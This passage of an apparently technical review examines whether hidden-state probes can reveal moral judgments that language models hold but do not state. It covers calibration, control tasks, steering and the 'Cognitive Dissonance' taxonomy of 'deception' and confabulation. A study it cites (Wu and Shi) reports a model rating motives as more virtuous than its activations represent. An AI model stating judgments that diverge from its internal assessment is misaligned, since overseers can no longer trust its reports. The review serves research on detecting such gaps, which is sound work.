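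A probe may be more trustworthy when it strongly contradicts the model's answer. In Wang's study of company accounts, about 23% of Qwen3-8B's unanimous answers were wrong. Among the 5% of unanimous answers that the probe rated most suspicious, 79% were wrong, but these errors made up only 17% of all wrong unanimous answers. Among the most suspicious 30%, 45% were wrong.

Other probes do worst on the errors that matter most here. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested probes on hard mathematics problems. They restarted the model from several points along each wrong solution and counted how often it reached the right answer. In some cases the model almost never succeeded, even from the beginning, while in others, which they call near misses, it could still reach the right answer until the end.

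Their probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.81. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it still rated 47% of the near misses as probably correct, along with about 80% of the wrong solutions to problems the model could almost never solve. Those problems are the closest match to consistently wrong vignettes.

A probe's failure on steady moral errors could come from how it was trained rather than from the activations it reads. The researchers also looked at solutions that a single step had made unrecoverable. The original probe usually rated these as more likely to be correct than near misses, while a probe with a different training design tended to do the opposite when reading the same activations.

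*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why steady errors are hard to detect. When a false answer follows from a strong association learned in training, the model's activations largely overlap with those for correct recall. A moral verdict that follows automatically from a word such as "stole" could be an error of this kind, and a probe might well give the same wrong verdict.

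### What the probe might be reading

Suppose the probe is right on most consistently wrong vignettes. It still might not be reading the model's own view of what is right.

#### What people would say

The labels record what annotators said, so a probe can predict them by detecting the model's estimate of what most people would say. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) showed that activations carry information about other people's views, using probes that could predict what a story's protagonist believed and what an observer who knew the facts believed. If a model predicts that people will condemn an act but itself judges the act acceptable, a probe that detects this prediction will contradict the model's verdict without revealing hidden moral knowledge.

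For factual claims, researchers can separate what is true from what people believe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained one probe to detect true statements and another to detect statements that people of a past era believed. The two probes used almost unrelated directions in the activations. Researchers can also use popular misconceptions to make a similar separation. The moral equivalent would be a set of acts that most people judge wrongly, but there is no agreed way to compile one.

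A partial check is to ask the model, in a separate prompt, what most people would say about each vignette. If it predicts the reference verdict but gives the opposite verdict itself, the probe may well be reading that prediction. Models seem able to distinguish such questions. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), their answers about what someone should do differed from their predictions of what people would do.

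#### Goodness of other kinds

A probe might also respond to goodness in general. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether models confuse moral value with good grammar and high prices. They described 17 actions, from very immoral to very moral, in four versions each, with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. In a second set of sentences, the same actions took place near cheap or expensive objects.

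People's ratings of morality and grammar had a correlation of only 0.05, compared with 0.46 for Qwen2.5-7B's ratings. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model gave a grammar score of −3.8 to a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.3 to one about paying for clean water. Its ratings of economic value had a correlation of 0.73 with the morality of the action, more than twice their correlation with the object's actual price.

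The confusion ran mainly from morality into the ratings of grammar and price. The same model's moral ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 and were almost unaffected by grammar or price. Its activations showed the same asymmetry. When the researchers reversed the moral direction there, the correlation between the model's economic ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. A moral probe is therefore unlikely to be reading grammar or price by mistake, at least in models like this one. The largest closed models did not show the confusion in their ratings.

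Prudence and manners are harder to separate from morality. Liga and colleagues found that the attention heads behind moral answers play much the same role in judgments of what is rude or unwise. Their pairs of phrases included comforting or mocking a crying child (a moral difference) and greeting or avoiding the host at a party (a difference in manners). Five annotators who did not know the intended categories rated 242 pairs, and the researchers kept 227. To separate moral content from the word "morally", they presented each pair twice, once ending in "is morally" and once in only "is".

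With the word "morally", the heads' share of the total effect on moral pairs was 1.00 times their share on pairs about other norms (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without it, the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). The heads were not simply detecting the word, since without it they still had four to five times the share of randomly chosen heads.

The word "morally" mattered much more for another set of components called features, which are recurring patterns that together approximate the whole activation. Many features that seemed to detect moral content were mostly detecting that word. They responded to neutral phrases ending in "morally", such as one about a harvest, at 70% to 99% of the level for moral phrases. Without the word, their response to moral phrases fell to between 1% and 33% of its former level. This could mislead a probe that separates moral texts from neutral ones. It matters less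 for a probe that separates acceptable acts from wrong ones, if every prompt asks the same question.

The models represented which norm was at stake. When the prompt asked what a phrase was a matter of, they favoured the annotators' category 81% to 92% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But this information had little effect on the verdict. In seven of the eight smaller models tested, removing or swapping the direction for moral words weakened the preference for the better act by only 2% to 11%. By contrast, a single direction shifted moral, other normative and purely descriptive judgments in all 14 models.

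If a verdict probe reads this general evaluation, its output need not contradict the model's steady verdict that an act is acceptable, because the model may represent the act as reckless or rude but not immoral.

#### The model's opinion of its own answer

Probes trained on correct and incorrect answers can instead detect whether the model would endorse an answer. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, asked four models mathematics and film questions, then asked them whether their own answers were correct. Lu found a direction that separated right from wrong answers in one subject, then tested it in the other on right answers that the model had rejected and wrong answers that it had endorsed. In all eight comparisons, the direction tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones.

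This suggests checking a moral verdict by asking the model whether it was right. If the model answers no, the probe has found a judgment that a follow-up question can also bring out. If it answers yes, the probe contradicts both the verdict and the model's assessment of it, which makes it look less likely that the model privately agrees with the probe. Lu's questions all had mixed answers across eight samples, so the result may not carry over to verdicts that never vary.

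### Controls, transfer and interventions

Someone who defends the hidden-judgment reading can try to rule out these alternatives with a control task, which keeps the same activations but replaces the labels with arbitrary ones. If a probe still does well, it is probably memorising. Wang's probes fell to about 0.5 with shuffled labels, as they should. This shows that the probes need the real labels, but not whether they learn morality or opinion from them.

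A more demanding test is to compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the text. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) does this for every probe, using a classifier that sees only the question. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of rule-based and consequence-based moral reasoning, shows why this comparison is necessary. Two classifiers based on word frequencies were perfect on the original data but scored 50% and 44% on items without the original templates' wording. The probe scored 59% on those items, which is better but still low.

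*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* gives stronger evidence that moral probes can detect more than vocabulary. The sentences in each of its pairs share a morally loaded verb, so the probe has to use the context. On sentence constructions absent from its training data, the probe scored 0.85, compared with 0.60 for a classifier that only counts words.

Transfer to a new dataset also makes surface features a less likely explanation, but a probe that reads majority opinion should transfer to any dataset with majority labels. In Lu's experiments, the component for the model's endorsement of its answers transferred most reliably, while the component for correctness ranked the conflicting cases worse than chance.

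Interventions test whether a direction affects what the model does. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) added a moral direction to the activations of Gemma 2 9B, which changed the odds of the model's choices about threefold on 200 items from another source. A direction of the same size for favourable but morally irrelevant content changed them by only about 6%, so the effect was not just a response to favourable content in general. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) likewise shifted models' verdicts on candidate answers by adding a direction found without labels. Steering with Xu and colleagues' probes changed which option the model chose but did not make it more accurate.

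Adding a direction doesn't show that the model already held the judgment, because a strong enough push towards "wrong" could change the verdict whatever the model represented before. Removing the direction is a better test. If the model represents the break-in as wrong and a later step overrides this, removal should push its output scores further towards "acceptable". If the scores don't move, the verdict probably doesn't depend on what the probe reads.

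*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria for calling an internal state a belief: accuracy, coherence with other beliefs, uniformity across subjects, and use by the model. A probe that predicts labels well meets only the first. A hidden moral judgment should also affect something else the model does, even if it never affects the stated verdict. If a model always calls the break-in acceptable but refuses to help plan one, the refusal would be better evidence than a probe alone. Without such evidence, a contradiction shows at most that the annotators' verdict can be predicted from the activations.

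### A test with motives

Wu and Shi have come closest to testing the argument on moral questions, though they studied motives rather than verdicts. In their scenario, a doctor learns that a colleague bills an insurer for services never provided, and either keeps quiet or reports it. Compared with people, language models attribute less malice and more concern for others to the doctor who reports the colleague. Wu and Shi asked whether models represent the malice internally but leave it out of their answers.

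Four probes were trained on 70 everyday events, each written in four versions that differ only in the stated motive. The probes then read Gemma 4 12B's activations just before it rated the doctor's motives. Both the probe's reading and the model's rating are scaled so that 1 is the level for texts that state the motive and 0 is the level for texts that state its opposite. The table gives the results when the doctor reports the fraud within the clinic.

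| Motive | Probe's reading | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Intent to harm the colleague | 0.10 | −0.02 |

The probe's readings and the model's ratings did not differ reliably for the two selfish or hostile motives, so there was no sign of hidden malice. The probe could have detected malice, because its reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01 when the text explicitly described the doctor as wanting to harm the colleague. For duty and concern for others, the model's ratings were much higher than the probe's readings. Wu and Shi conclude that the model reports more virtue than it represents internally.

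A gap can also come from a weakness in the probe. When the researchers added a sentence that made the two doctors rivals for a position, the model's rating of self-interest rose by 0.50 but the probe's reading rose by only 0.03. The probe was trained on texts that state motives openly, so it may have missed one that was only implied. The same weakness could explain some of the apparent excess of virtue. The internal readings come from one model and one scenario, but a study of verdicts could use the same design.

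### When some answers already match the reference

The argument for hidden moral knowledge fails for a mostly wrong vignette because the model sometimes states the reference verdict. If it does so in 3 of 30 answers, a probe that favours this verdict shows at most that the activations indicate it more strongly than the answers do.

A probe can't contradict a verdict that flips, because the model has no steady answer. If the probe gives "wrong" a probability of 0.9 while the answers split 15–15, it is more confident than the model but does not favour the opposite verdict. The probe may be a useful tie-breaker on clear cases, but on real dilemmas, where a two-way probe still has to favour one side, the even split may be the better guide to the model's state. Reblitz-Richardson argues that models represent the moral tension in a dilemma rather than a settled judgment.

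Because 30 samples can miss a rare verdict by chance, a researcher should also draw more before calling a judgment unstated.

### Sorting disagreements by confidence

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, classified disagreements between probes and answers by the confidence of each. They gave two small models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two-choice factual questions from three datasets. For each question, they compared the probabilities that the model's output and a linear probe gave to the correct answer, and divided both probability scales into thirds.

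*Cognitive Dissonance: Why Do Language Model Outputs Disagree with Internal Representations of Truthfulness?* describes three kinds of disagreement between a model's output and a probe. In "deception", the output is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. The paper uses this word only for consistency with earlier research and doesn't claim any intent to mislead. In "confabulation", the output is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. In "heterogeneity", the probe and the output do better on different questions, for example when one is confident where the other is not.

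Repeated sampling approximates the same classification. For a one-word verdict at temperature 1, the share of matching samples estimates the output probability, so the boundaries fall at 10 and 20 matches out of 30.

| Matches out of 30 | Probe confident in the reference verdict | Probe unsure | Probe confident in the opposite verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9: consistently wrong, most of mostly wrong | "Deception" | Model confabulation | Agreement |
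| 10–20: flipping and nearby tallies | Heterogeneity | Agreement | Heterogeneity |
| 21–30: most of mostly right, always right | Agreement | Probe confabulation | Probe error |

The label "deception" covers tallies from 0 to 9, so it includes cases where the model gives the reference verdict in nearly a third of its answers. Only a tally of 0, where the model never gives that verdict, fits the argument for a hidden judgment.

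Liu and colleagues found that in most disagreements either the probe or the output was uncertain. "Deception" was common only on CREAK, a set of true and false claims, where the probe also made many confident errors. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration: their probabilities more closely matched how often they were right. The probes probably also benefited from training on many labelled examples, while the models had seen none. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL itself on such examples, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on science questions and 4.0 on CREAK, but the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on the third dataset.

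If moral verdicts follow this pattern, a probe that contradicts a steady verdict will usually be unsure, perhaps giving "wrong" a probability of 0.6, which is weak evidence of a hidden judgment. But the models that showed it are very old, and current models give much steadier moral verdicts. More of the disagreements between model and probe could therefore involve a confident answer from the model, and we would need a new test to see how often the probe is confident too.

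Liu and colleagues also combined the two probabilities:

p = λ · p_probe + (1 − λ) · p_output

On science questions, GPT-J's output was right 84.1% of the time, the probe 88.6% and the two combined 90.5%. Suppose the output and the probe are weighted equally, and the probe gives the reference verdict a probability of 0.9. If the model's answers split 15–15, the combined probability of the reference verdict is 0.70. If the model is consistently wrong, it is only 0.45, so the model's answer stands. To overturn that answer, the researcher would have to give the probe a weight above 0.56. Only the probe's measured accuracy on consistently wrong vignettes could justify that weight.
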